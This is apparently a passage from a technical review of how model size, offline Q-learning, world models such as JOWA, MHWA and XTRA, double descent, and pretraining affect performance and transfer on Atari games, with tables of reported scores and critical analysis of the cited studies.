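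On the mediocre recordings, enlarging the decision transformer raised its score far less than switching to Q-learning did. By the same calculation, the decision transformer scores about 24% with 40 million parameters and 30% with 200 million, and the larger version wins in 20 of the 40 games. On Lee and colleagues' larger dataset, the same increase in size raised the IQM from 95% to 126%, which is a similar gain in proportion but a much larger one in percentage points.

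The two sets of recordings differ in size as well as quality, so the decision transformer might have done badly on the first set partly because it had a fifth as much data. Scaled Q-learning's lead over its recordings may also be smaller than it appears. The 51% is an average that includes the DQN agent's earliest attempts, and the agent probably played better than that by the end of the first 20%. The recordings also used sticky actions, which the tests did not.

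Results vary widely by game. On the mediocre recordings, Scaled Q-learning beat the human score in 17 of the 40 games. It scored 351 points in Breakout, against 39 for the larger decision transformer, but only 767 in Time Pilot, where random play earns 3,568. Scaled Q-learning's success is unusual for offline reinforcement learning. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, note that such methods often do worse than imitation, even though they should be able to learn from poorer data.

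### JOWA trains a world model and a Q-function together

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues expected a transformer to be a good next step for offline Q-learning. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues built one called JOWA in *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining* (2024). An image compressor turns each screen into 36 tokens, and a transformer reads eight screens with their actions. One set of output layers predicts the next screen, the reward and whether the game will end. Another predicts categorical returns for each action and is trained with the conservative penalty. A learned label identifies the game, so all the games share output layers.

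A single transformer learns both kinds of prediction. The targets for the next screen and reward come from the recordings, and Cheng and colleagues argue that training on them stabilises Q-learning in large networks.

JOWA also plans while it plays. It takes the actions with the highest Q-values, predicts what would follow, and scores each path of two steps as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ² max Q(s₂, a)

where the two rewards and the situation s₂ come from the world model. It then takes the first action of the best path.

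Cheng and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 15 games, using a random 10% of two of the five DQN-Replay runs. This sample contains 10 million interactions per game, the same number as the mediocre dataset for Scaled Q-learning. But because it includes expert play from the end of each run, the DQN agents had to play 100 million interactions per game to produce it.

| Parameters | IQM without planning (%) | IQM with planning (%) | Median with planning (%) |
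|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 27.1 | 37.1 | 36.0 |
| 70 million | 45.1 | 48.5 | 43.2 |
| 150 million | 50.8 | 78.9 | 45.6 |

(The middle IQM also appears as 47.6% in the text of the paper, but the printed game scores give 48.5%.)

Larger versions scored higher, but most of the gain from 70 million to 150 million parameters appears only with planning. The largest model may predict the game more accurately, which would make its plans more reliable. However, planning added 10 points at the smallest size, about 3 at the middle one and 28 at the largest, which is too irregular to show a trend. The median also rose by only 2.4 points between the two larger models. With so few games, large changes in three or four can move the IQM a lot. The largest model was not the best in Centipede and Star Gunner. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that size lowers the score in some games, and neither larger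 models nor longer training fixed this.

Planning is also slow. On seven games, it cut JOWA's speed from 10.8 frames per second to 1.26.

Cheng and colleagues retrained the earlier methods on the same data. The decision transformer reached 49.8%, about the same as the largest JOWA without planning, and Scaled Q-learning reached 42.0%. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite order on mediocre recordings. One likely reason for the difference is that the random sample contains expert play, which favours return conditioning. Another is that Scaled Q-learning had 1.75 million updates here instead of 10 million. Cheng and colleagues also had to reproduce Scaled Q-learning because its code did not run as released.

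They tested JOWA's parts on six games with the 40-million-parameter model:

| Version | IQM (%) |
|---|---|
| Full JOWA | 112.3 |
| No world-model loss | 65.9 |
| No conservative penalty | 63.7 |
| Half of the training data imagined by the world model | 46.4 |
| Q-learning loss doesn't train the transformer | 30.7 |
| Squared error instead of categorical returns | 12.6 |

Squared error was much worse, as it was for Scaled Q-learning. The world-model loss clearly helped at 40 million parameters, but Cheng and colleagues' argument is about large networks. To test that argument, they would also have to remove the loss from the 150-million-parameter model.

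### A smaller successor in 2026

*MHWA* (2026) describes a 77-million-parameter successor to JOWA with the same objective but a different transformer. A high-level network reads only every fourth token and summarises how the game is developing. A second network predicts every token using a mixture of four experts, with two active at a time. Its router chooses the experts based on both the summary and the current token, so different games and situations can use different parameters.

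The original source of DQN-Replay is no longer public, so the researchers used a copy from another benchmark that lacks one of JOWA's 15 games. On the other 14, again with a random 10% of the data, MHWA had an IQM of 88.4% over three training runs (95% confidence interval 73.6% to 103.1%). The researchers also retrained the 70-million-parameter JOWA three times and got 52.9% (45.9% to 60.2%). The intervals don't overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

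The published scores for JOWA with 150 million parameters work out to 83.3% on the same games. MHWA therefore gets about the same result with half as many parameters, and its training takes 71% less computation per sequence. The two agents are good at different games, though. MHWA scored 2,948 points to the larger JOWA's 745 in Space Invaders, but 882 to JOWA's 5,316 in Carnival.

### The problem of long horizons

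The strongest doubts about whether offline Q-learning scales come from research outside Atari. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested existing methods on harder tasks, with datasets up to 1,000 times the usual size. Many of the methods stopped improving well below the best possible score. The paper attributes this mainly to the *horizon*, the number of steps over which an agent must work out the consequences of an action.

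Q-learning carries information about a reward backwards through its own estimates, and each estimate can add an error. If every update adds an error of up to ε, the total can reach

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε ÷ (1 − γ)

which is 100ε when γ is 0.99, the value in Scaled Q-learning. Using three recorded rewards in each target, as Scaled Q-learning does, means fewer estimates in the chain. For the same error per update, the limit is then ε ÷ (1 − γ³), or about 34ε. In the experiments of *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, several ways of shortening the horizon made large datasets much more useful.

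These findings are compatible with the Atari results. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues mainly enlarged the network, while the later study enlarged the dataset and used different tasks. The Atari games were also relatively favourable to Q-learning, because Lee and colleagues had left out games in which DQN hardly scores, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

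## When a larger world model helps on 100,000 interactions per game

The larger networks that gained from offline training had at least 10 million recorded interactions per game. With only the 100,000 interactions in Atari 100k, a larger network might simply memorise the recordings.

Kim trained world models of different sizes on 100,000 recorded interactions per game. Among models trained on a single game, larger ones predicted better in 12 of the 26 games and worse in six. A model trained on all 26 games didn't get worse as its size increased, at least up to 1.2 billion parameters, but single-game models still predicted more accurately.

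### How the world model works

Kim used standard parts throughout, so that differences between models would come from their size rather than their design.

The image encoder, a *variational autoencoder*, compresses each 64 × 64-pixel colour screen into 512 numbers called *latents*, and a second network learns to rebuild the screen from them. The encoder gives a mean and a spread for each latent and draws its value at random, which adds some noise to the data. Kim trained one encoder on all 26 games and used it for every world model, so even the single-game models benefit a little from recordings of the other 25 games.

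The transformer predicts what happens next. It reads up to 144 interactions, or 9.6 seconds of play, as a sequence of latents, actions and rewards. After each reward it predicts the next latents, and after each action it predicts the reward and whether the episode will end. Its loss is

squared error of the latents + 0.00001 × cross-entropy of the reward

Because the reward has such a small weight, a low loss mostly means that the model predicts the next screen well.

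The policy practises inside these predictions, in stretches of 32 interactions. Kim trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how much each update can change the policy. The rewards come from a separate small network, trained on the same recordings. If this network predicted rewards that the real game would not give, the policy would learn to pursue them, so Kim chose the version whose predicted rewards were most often real. All the world models for a game use the same reward network, so any difference between them comes from the screens they predict.

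### The play behind the recordings

Random play seldom reaches the later stages of games such as Hero, Frostbite and Qbert, and a world model can't learn about stages it has never seen. Kim therefore trained a PPO specialist in each real game first, for up to 50,000 rounds of 128 interactions in 16 copies of the game:

50,000 × 128 × 16 = 102.4 million interactions

This is about 79 days of play, and 1,024 times as much as Kim then recorded. (Training ended early if the score stopped improving, so some games may have taken less.)

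These specialists then played the 100,000 interactions, with some random actions mixed in. At interaction i, the probability of a random action was

1 − log₁₀(1 + i) ÷ 5

The share of random actions fell from 100% at the start to 40% after 1,000 interactions, 20% after 10,000 and zero at the end. Only about 9% of all actions were random. They were included because a policy that is still learning makes mistakes, and a world model trained only on skilled play would have no examples of what follows those mistakes.

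An agent actually limited to 100,000 interactions would collect very different data, much of it clumsy play from the first stage of each game. It would also have to train its world model while collecting that data. Kim leaves that setting to future work. Model size might have a different effect there, since early play covers fewer situations and a large model might memorise them sooner.

### Overfitting and double descent

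A model *overfits* when it learns accidental details of its training data that don't carry over to new data. Researchers detect this by comparing the *training loss*, the error on the data the model learned from, with the *validation loss*, the error on data held back from training. A model that has memorised its training data has a training loss near zero but a much higher validation loss.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* that validation loss can fall again after following the traditional U-shaped curve as models grow. The U was expected because small models are too simple to capture the pattern and large ones fit the noise. The researchers trained a simple kind of network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and kept adding features to it. The error on new images fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000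 features, where the network could just fit every training image exactly and its predictions on new images were useless. With still more features, the error fell again to below its earlier minimum.

The *interpolation threshold* is the size at which a model can just fit its training data. *Double descent* is the pattern in which test error falls, rises and falls again as model size increases.

A small example shows why a model at the threshold can predict poorly. Suppose the model predicts y = w₁x₁, and its only training example has x₁ = 0.1 and y = 1. Fitting this example exactly requires w₁ = 10. If the recorded y was too high by 0.1, then w₁ is too high by 1, and the prediction for a new case with x₁ = 1 will be too high by 1, ten times the original error.

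With a second input, which equals 1 in the training example, the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Many pairs of weights now fit exactly, including (10, 0) and (0, 1). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training a linear model from near-zero weights finds the exact fit with the smallest weights, which here are about (0.10, 0.99). The same recording error now shifts w₁ by only 0.01 and w₂ by 0.1. The extra parameter makes the model less sensitive to noise, even though both models fit the training data perfectly.

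*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern in modern image networks and translation transformers. It defines a training procedure's *effective model complexity* as the largest number of examples the procedure can fit with almost no error. A larger model should do better when this number is far below or far above the number of examples available, but may do worse when the two are close. More data moves the peak in test error towards larger models, and in one translation experiment some models got worse with 4.5 times as many examples.

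### Four patterns in 26 games

Kim trained a separate transformer for each game at seven depths, from 2 to 96 layers. Every layer had a width of 512, so the models ranged from about 6 million to 300 million parameters. The results are averages over eight runs.

| As the model gets larger, prediction | Number of games | Games |
|---|---|---|
| gets worse | 6 | Alien, Amidar, Breakout, Gopher, Kangaroo, Ms Pacman |
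| gets worse, then better | 2 | Pong, Qbert |
| gets better | 12 | Assault, Asterix, Boxing, Chopper Command, Crazy Climber, Demon Attack, Hero, Jamesbond, Krull, Private Eye, Road Runner, Up N Down |
| stays about the same | 6 | Bank Heist, Battle Zone, Freeway, Frostbite, Kung Fu Master, Seaquest |

The effect of depth on validation loss varied by game. In Amidar, the loss was lowest at 8 to 12 layers, not in the smallest model, and rose at 24, 48 and 96. In Pong, it fell up to 8 layers, rose from 12 to 48, and then dropped to its lowest value at 96, a full double descent. In Assault, it fell steadily with depth. In Freeway, models with 4 layers or more had nearly identical losses.

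The average over all 26 games improved with depth up to 48 layers, but a large model is the wrong choice for Amidar.

Other researchers have also found that the effect of model size depends on the task. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* reports that world models follow laws linking loss to the best model size, but the numbers in those laws depend heavily on the task, the architecture and how the data are split into tokens. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no such laws exist for reinforcement learning environments in general.

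### Does the predictability of a game explain its pattern?

Kim's explanation is that some games are harder to predict, which is different from being harder to play. In Alien, Amidar and Ms Pacman, the model has to track a maze and several enemies that move independently. In Breakout, a tiny error in the ball's predicted angle soon puts it in the wrong place. In Freeway, cars cross the screen at constant speeds, so a small model can learn to predict nearly everything. According to Kim, games that are harder to predict have a higher interpolation threshold. Even the smallest models are past the threshold for Assault, while Pong's lies within the range of sizes tested and Amidar's lies beyond 96 layers.

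The explanation fits some games well and others badly, and Kim came up with it after seeing the results. Bank Heist is also a maze game with pursuing enemies, and Kim elsewhere compares its screens to those of Alien and Ms Pacman, yet model size made no difference in Bank Heist. Seaquest, where submarines and sharks come from both sides, is in the same group as Freeway. A stronger test would rank the games by some measure of predictability before training any large models, then check whether the ranking predicts the four groups.

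A bigger problem is that Kim's own training losses don't support the claim about Amidar. The interpolation threshold is the point where training loss gets close to zero, which happened in Amidar in models with 4 or more layers. Kim reasonably argues that the large models had not failed to train, since the 96-layer models had near-zero training loss in every game. But this also means that the large Amidar models had already reached the threshold in the usual sense, and their predictions still got worse as they grew.

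A rough calculation points the same way. Belkin and colleagues expect a network to need about as many parameters as there are training examples times outputs. Kim's models predict 512 latents for each of up to 100,000 interactions, so they would need

100,000 × 512 ≈ 51 million parameters

Each layer has about 3 million parameters, so the estimated threshold is around 16 layers. This matches Pong, where the loss was worst somewhere between 12 and 48 layers, but it doesn't explain why Amidar was still getting worse at 96 layers. Successive screens are very similar, so the real threshold is probably lower, as the training losses suggest.

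Kim could reply that nobody knows how wide the harmful zone around the threshold is. Nakkiran and colleagues say its width depends on the data and the training procedure in ways they don't fully understand, so Amidar's could be unusually wide. The four patterns are useful findings in any case, but Kim's account of where each game's threshold lies is much less certain.

### Depth and weight decay as alternative explanations

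Kim made the single-game models larger only by adding layers. In Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020), *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, image networks kept improving as they got wider, but their test error fell and then rose as they got deeper. All of these networks, including the deepest ones with about 100 layers, classified every training image correctly, so failed training can't explain the rise.

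Amidar looks similar, since its losses also form a U and the models on the rising side fit their training data. The comparison is imperfect because transformers differ from convolutional networks and 12 of Kim's games improved with depth. Still, depth rather than overall size may be what makes models do worse in Amidar. Training 8-layer models of different widths on the same recordings would settle this.

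Another possibility is that the large models needed stronger *regularisation*, which is anything in training that discourages a model from fitting noise. Kim used a weight decay of 0.1 for every size. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a study of language models by a different Kim, found that this common setting is far too weak when data are scarce. They trained models on a fixed 200 million tokens of web text. With the standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data separately for each size:

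| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. It closely followed the formula

loss = 0.05 ÷ N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The second term is a floor. A larger model gets more out of the same text, but even an infinitely large one would not get below 3.43. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) also found that a weight decay of 1.0 removed about 70% of the overfitting caused by repeated text.

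The Atari models repeated their data far more often. Each update used 16 sequences of 144 interactions, so about 43 updates used as many interactions as the whole recording contains. Training ended only after 100,000 updates without improvement, or about 2,300 passes through the data. If weight decay were tuned for each model size, larger models might well do better in some of the six games where they did worse, as they already did in 12 others.

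Results from image generators make this more plausible. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, trained generators with up to about 240 million parameters on small sets of face photographs. Without regularisation, the loss on new images peaked and then fell as the models grew, but it levelled off above its earlier minimum because the large models had moved towards memorising the training images. Large models did best when the researchers stopped training at the right moment. So a model can be well past its threshold and still do worse than a smaller one, and regularisation such as early stopping can reverse the order.

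Stopping training early often removes double descent. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, say that one should not expect it with suitable regularisation, and that it is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size. Kim stopped training early, so the rise and fall in Pong is somewhat surprising, but there are precedents. In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025), early stopping removed the peak for a network trained on 3,000 particle collisions, but a peak appeared for a deeper network trained on 150,000.

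There is little other evidence of double descent in reinforcement learning. *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli, 2025) reports preliminary signs of it in Frozen Lake, a toy game on a small grid. But the paper measures how random the agent's choices were during training, not how well the agent did in new situations.

### One model for all 26 games

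Kim also trained a single transformer on the recordings of all 26 games, 2.6 million interactions in total. The table lists its five versions. Kim reports about 1.2 billion parameters for the largest. The other parameter counts are estimates from the usual formula for transformers, 12 × width² per layer.

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Training loss near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 25 million | no |
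| 8 | 1,024 | 100 million | no |
| 4 | 2,048 | 200 million | yes |
| 8 | 2,048 | 400 million | yes |
| 24 | 2,048 | 1.2 billion | yes |

Among the three versions that could fit their data, validation loss fell or levelled off as size increased in every game, including Alien, Amidar and Pong, where single-game models had got worse over part of the range. Kim concludes that training on varied games protects against overfitting on each one, and that a shared model can therefore be made larger with much less risk.

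However, the shared models may have been too small for their size to hurt performance. They had 26 times as much data as the single-game models, so it is fairer to compare the two by parameters per recorded interaction. The largest shared model has about 460, the same as a single-game model with 46 million parameters, or about 15 layers. The other two have the same ratios as single-game models with roughly 5 and 2.5 layers. The single-game Amidar models also improved with depth over most of that range, and were best at 8 to 12 layers. A shared model would need nearly 8 billion parameters to have the same ratio as a 96-layer single-game model.

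The shared models also had at most 24 layers. If great depth caused the harm in Amidar, they were mostly too shallow to show it.

Sharing one model across games also reduced accuracy. Kim compared single-game and shared models with 24 layers and a width of 512 in four games, and the single-game models had a lower validation loss in all four. This negative transfer may be smaller than it appears here, because the shared model was probably too small. By the same formula, both kinds of model have about 75 million parameters, and even the shared version with 100 million was too small to fit the data of all the games. A comparison with equal total parameters would match 26 single-game models of this size with a shared model of about 2 billion parameters. Kim still concludes that enlarging the shared model has not so far overcome negative transfer, and that single-game models remain more accurate.

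### Testing variety separately from the amount of data

The shared model had more data than a single-game model, and more varied data, and either difference could have prevented overfitting. Kim ran a small experiment to separate the two, keeping the total fixed at 100,000 interactions. One set of models trained only on Amidar. A second set trained on half Amidar and half Assault, and a third on half Amidar and half Gopher. Kim measured the lowest validation loss at each depth from 2 to 96 layers, over four runs.

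| Training data | Effect on Amidar's validation loss |
|---|---|
| Amidar only | rises sharply between 12 and 24 layers |
| Half Amidar, half Assault | keeps falling up to 48 layers, rises at 96 |
| Half Amidar, half Gopher | rises only slightly later than with Amidar alone |

The total amount of data was the same in all three cases, so it can't explain why overfitting started later with Assault. This is the best evidence in the study that variety helps. It also avoids the problem with the shared models, because all three cases have the same number of parameters per interaction at any given depth.

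Larger models do better on Assault and worse on Gopher. If variety alone were responsible, Gopher should have helped about as much as Assault. Perhaps the second game in a pair has to be one whose patterns a large model can learn without memorising them. With only one game of each kind, though, the difference could also be a peculiarity of Assault or Gopher.

The experiment doesn't include a model trained on the 50,000 Amidar interactions alone. Using less data can change where overfitting begins, so some of the delay might come from halving the Amidar recordings rather than from adding another game. Adding Gopher had only a weak effect, even though the models trained with Gopher had just as little Amidar data, which suggests that halving the recordings isn't the whole explanation.

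Even if the mixed models' loss began to rise only with more layers, they may have predicted Amidar worse at every depth because they had half the Amidar data. For someone who wants to play Amidar well, the lowest loss matters more than the number of layers at which it occurs. Kim describes these results as preliminary.

### From prediction loss to game scores

To find out whether better predictions lead to better play, Kim trained policies inside the single-game world models and tested them in the real games. Each policy could train for as many interactions as the PPO specialist had, up to about 100 million, but the world model simulated all of them.

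With the best world model for each game, the policies reached a median score of 0.770 and a mean of 0.749, where 0 is random play and 1 is the PPO specialist that produced the recordings. These scores can't be compared with the human-normalised scores of BBF or Mixture-of-World Models, because they are scaled to the specialist rather than to a human. For example, if random play earns nothing in a game and the specialist earns 200 points, a policy at 0.770 earns 154 points. That is 154% of the human score if the human earned 100, but 15% if the human earned 1,000.

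A world model can recover most of a specialist's skill from 100,000 interactions of mostly skilled play. In Amidar, Gopher and Seaquest, the new policies beat the specialists. Larger world models predicted worse in two of those games, so a policy can still play well where this happens, as long as the model is the right size.

Kim then tested in four games whether the model size with the lower loss also gave the better policy, using 16 trials for each. In Amidar and Qbert, policies trained in 12-layer models scored significantly higher than those trained in larger ones. In Demon Attack, where larger models predict better, the 48-layer model gave a better policy than the 24-layer one. In Kung Fu Master, the 4-layer and 8-layer models gave about equally good policies. So the size that predicted better gave the better policy in all three games where size changed the loss. The policy and the reward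 network were the same for both sizes, so the differences probably come from the predicted screens.

Across the 26 games, policies tended to do better where the reward network was more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.414. In some games, a better reward network might therefore raise the score more than a larger transformer would.

All of these policies trained in single-game models. Kim measured only the shared model's prediction loss, whereas Pu and colleagues measured ScaleZero's game scores. It is therefore unknown how well a policy would play after training in the 1.2-billion-parameter model, or whether it would play better than one trained in a smaller shared model.

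## Learning a new game after training on others

So far, researchers have tested the generalists on the games they trained on. Training on many games could also help a network learn a new game with less play. Researchers call the earlier training *pretraining* and the further training on the new game *fine-tuning*. *Positive transfer* means that a pretrained network does better than the same network starting from random weights, given the same data from the new game.

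The tests come in three forms:

- fine-tuning on a small recorded sample of a new game
- live learning on a variant of a game in the pretraining data, such as Breakout with hidden bricks
- live learning on a new game, where the agent has to collect all of its own experience

Pretraining clearly helped when agents learned from recorded samples and when they learned variants of the games they had trained on. When agents learned new games through live play, ordinary fine-tuning helped little. The only method with substantial gains kept training on the old games while learning the new ones.

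### Fine-tuning on 1% of the recordings

Lee and colleagues held back five games from pretraining: Alien and Ms Pacman (mazes), Pong (ball tracking), and Space Invaders and Star Gunner (shooting). For each game, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the pretrained Multi-Game Decision Transformer on 1% of that game's DQN-Replay recordings.

The paper gives the size of this 1% as 1 million steps in the main text and about 500,000 in an appendix. The larger figure is probably 1% of the two DQN runs per game used in pretraining, and the smaller is probably 1% of a single run, which contains 50 million interactions. The smaller figure is more plausible because the main text also describes the sample as drawn from a 50-million-step dataset. 500,000 steps is about nine hours of play, or five times the Atari 100k budget, but they are sampled at random from the whole run and so include skilled play.

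The Multi-Game Decision Transformer did best after fine-tuning, and its score rose with model size. With conservative Q-learning, the largest networks did much worse on the new games than smaller ones. Every pretrained method, including pretrained conservative Q-learning, beat conservative Q-learning trained on the sample alone, so pretraining helped even when the method stayed the same. However, Lee and colleagues did not train a decision transformer from scratch on the samples, so it is unclear how much of the Multi-Game Decision Transformer's score came from training on the other 41 games.

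They also compared the decision transformer with methods that pretrain a network only to represent the game well. *Contrastive predictive coding* trains the network to tell the true next screen from screens picked at random. A masked method, modelled on the language model BERT, hides parts of a recorded sequence and trains the network to identify the missing screens. Both did worse than the decision transformer, and adding action prediction to the masked method made little difference.

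Lee and colleagues conclude that learning to represent screens is not enough for good transfer. That may be true, but they fine-tuned all three of these agents by plain imitation on recordings that contain a lot of poor play, while the decision transformer could aim for high returns. Part of its lead may therefore come from how it used the new game's recordings rather than from what it had learned before.

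*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes* reports a test of Scaled Q-learning on the same five games, using 1% of the data from one DQN run. The researchers kept the pretrained image-processing layers and randomly reinitialized the later layers. After fine-tuning, Scaled Q-learning scored 82% higher than the other methods on average, and 45% higher than the same network trained from scratch.

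The 45% is the better measure of transfer, because the 82% also reflects differences between the algorithms. One rival model, which had learned to fill in hidden parts of the screen, was at a further disadvantage because the researchers froze its image-processing layers during fine-tuning, so they could not adapt to the new game.

Both figures are relative improvements in score. If the untrained network reached 40% of DQN's score, for example, a 45% improvement would take it to 58%. Like other comparisons at a fixed budget, they don't measure how much data pretraining saves.

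### Five and a half minutes of expert play

Cheng and colleagues used far less data to fine-tune JOWA, their agent with a shared world model and Q-function. After pretraining it on 15 games, they gave it 5,000 interactions from each of five new games (Gravitar, Ms Pacman, Pong, Robotank and Yars' Revenge). That is about five and a half minutes of play, or roughly four episodes, per game.

The table gives scores on a scale where random play is 0% and DQN is 100%. With five games, the IQM averages only the middle three scores.

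| Parameters | Pretrained | Source of the 5,000 interactions | IQM (% of DQN's score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | yes | last 20% of DQN's training | 49.8 |
| 70 million | yes | last 20% | 60.3 |
| 150 million | yes | last 20% | 64.7 |
| 150 million | yes | whole run | 51.1 |
| 150 million | yes | first 20% | 38.3 |
| 150 million | no | last 20% | 18.1 |

Even when trained on 5,000 interactions of early, mostly poor play, the pretrained network scored twice as high as one trained from scratch on expert play. This gap probably exaggerates the benefit of pretraining, because 150 million parameters is a lot for 5,000 interactions. A much smaller network trained from scratch might have scored higher.

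Larger pretrained models did better, but the evidence for this is weak when comparing the two largest. The 150-million-parameter model has a higher interquartile mean (IQM) than the 70-million-parameter model but a lower median (61.5% versus 71.5%).

The count of 5,000 interactions also leaves out a lot of play. DQN played 40 million interactions in each game before the last 20% of its training began. Cheng and colleagues also reported the best-scoring version of each agent saved during fine-tuning, and finding that version takes play in the real game. They averaged scores over 16 episodes, so if those were about as long as the recorded ones, a single test took around 20,000 interactions, four times the fine-tuning data.

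Good recordings of gameplay are valuable when they are already available. After fine-tuning on them, JOWA averaged 2,017 points in Ms Pacman, compared with about 1,280 for EfficientZero after 100,000 interactions of its own play.

### Live learning on variants of known games

Many Atari cartridges came with extra game modes. After pretraining on the default modes, the Scaled Q-learning network trained on three harder ones through live play. In the Breakout mode, the bricks are invisible unless the ball has just hit one. The Freeway mode adds buses and faster traffic, and the Hero mode starts at level 5.

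The agent played 3 million frames of each variant, or 750,000 interactions. It scored well above both the same network trained from scratch and a single-game DQN that had played 50 million frames, about 16 times as many. (The paper's text calls the 50 million "steps", but two figure captions call them frames, and the 16-fold ratio holds only if both numbers use the same unit.) The scores are averages of only two runs.

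The 16-fold difference is not all due to pretraining, because Scaled Q-learning also has a much larger network than DQN and a better loss. Comparing it with the same network without pretraining separates the effect of pretraining from those of network size and loss, but only at 3 million frames.

It is also unclear whether training on 40 games mattered, since the pretraining data included millions of interactions from the default mode of each test game. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) reports that experts trained only on the default mode of Space Invaders, Breakout or Freeway can sometimes play a variant of that game quite well before any practice on it. So experience of the same game may be enough for transfer to its variants.

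### Why new games are harder to learn live

The Scaled Q-learning researchers also made a preliminary attempt at live learning on Space Invaders, which was not among the 40 games. It did not work well with any of the pretrained networks, although Space Invaders was one of the five games in the test with recorded samples. They speculate that the attempt lacked exploration, which means trying actions that might lead to something useful.

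An agent that learns from recordings does not need to explore. Suppose a new game gives its first point only after a particular sequence of five actions, with six possible actions at each step. An agent choosing actions at random will produce that sequence on average once in 6⁵ = 7,776 attempts. A skilled player's recording contains it in every episode, so the agent only has to learn that it is worth repeating. Skill at recognising objects on the screen helps with that, but does little to help an agent find the sequence without a recording.

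This explanation is convincing for games such as Montezuma's Revenge, but it fits Space Invaders less well, because random play scores 148 points and so the first rewards are easy to find. An agent still has to discover better tactics, but something else may also have gone wrong.

One possible explanation is *catastrophic forgetting*, where training on new data overwrites what a network learned earlier. The later layers of the Scaled Q-learning network started with random weights, so the agent at first played Space Invaders almost at random. Training on that play could have damaged the pretrained layers before the agent learned anything useful. The Breakout, Freeway and Hero agents also started this way and did well, but their image-processing layers already suited those games and needed less change.

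*On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that Atari games may also share little knowledge that a network can reuse, and the 2026 paper on Mixture-of-World Models draws a similar conclusion. In the 2022 study, agents based on a low-data version of Rainbow first trained on ten Atari games. Fine-tuning them on new games gave results close to training from scratch, whether the researchers kept the whole network or only its image-processing layers.

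### XTRA and the value of rehearsing old games

The best evidence that transfer can work in live play comes from Xu, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, XTRA, adds pretraining to EfficientZero, the specialist that plans with a learned world model:

1. A separate EfficientZero "teacher" learns each old game from recordings.
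2. A single network learns to reproduce the predictions of all the teachers. (Training one network on all the recordings directly gave low scores.)
3. This network learns the new game through 100,000 live interactions, while also continuing to train on the old recordings.

Continued training on the old games protects against forgetting, but an old game can also interfere with learning the new one. XTRA therefore weights each old game by the share of recent updates in which the cosine between its gradient and the new game's gradient was above 0.1. If the cosine rarely exceeds 0.1, the old game gets a weight near zero.

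Xu and colleagues tested on five shooting games and five maze games. For each game, they pretrained on the other four of the same type. The table gives scores relative to EfficientZero trained from scratch, over five runs per game.

| Version | Mean (%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero from scratch | 100 | 100 |
| EfficientZero from scratch, larger network | 79 | 91 |
| XTRA | 123 | 125 |
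| XTRA without old recordings during live play | 104 | 112 |
| XTRA without pretraining | 96 | 85 |
| XTRA with equal weights for all old games | 138 | 104 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the mean by only 4%, which fits the weak results of the other live tests. The gain came from combining the old recordings with pretraining; the recordings alone were not enough. Equal weights produced the highest mean, mostly because the Demon Attack score rose from 11,523 to 51,046. Equal weights were much worse for several maze games.

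XTRA improved on EfficientZero in eight of the ten games. The average improvement was 36% in shooting games and 11% in maze games. When Xu and colleagues pretrained on maze games and tested on shooting games, performance was about the same as training from scratch. The choice of pretraining games therefore matters, although weighting them kept unsuitable games from lowering performance.

In a broader test, XTRA pretrained on eight games of various types and then learned five others. Its mean human-normalised score was 187%, against 129% for EfficientZero, but its median was only slightly higher, at 35% against 33%. Krull and Assault account for about 98% of the gain in the mean. XTRA did worse than EfficientZero in Seaquest.

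The mean also rose with the number of old games, from 123% with none to 165% with two, 174% with four and 187% with eight. Two games provided two-thirds of the gain. More games also meant more recordings, so the improvement beyond two games could have come from extra data rather than extra variety.

### Which parts of the network transfer

Xu and colleagues also tried keeping only some pretrained parts. Keeping just the image-processing network was only slightly better than starting from scratch. Most of the benefit appeared once they also kept the part that predicts how the game responds to an action. This could help explain why Scaled Q-learning, which had no world model to carry over, failed on Space Invaders.

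*Multi-Environment Pretraining Enables Transfer to Action Limited Datasets* (2022) supports the same conclusion. The new game's recordings mostly lacked the player's actions, so the researchers pretrained a network on four other games to guess which action led from one screen to the next, then used it to fill in the missing actions. Scores were up to about 500% higher than with the new game's data alone, and most of the benefit came from pretraining the action-guessing network.

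Xu and colleagues found that pretraining did not help CURL, a model-free agent. They gave it similar pretraining on the same games, and its mean score relative to EfficientZero was 74% without pretraining and 72% with it.

A larger image-processing network helped XTRA slightly but clearly hurt EfficientZero trained from scratch. With the larger network, XTRA beat EfficientZero in all ten games. Pretraining therefore kept the larger network from hurting performance at 100,000 interactions.

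### Newer results on simulated robots

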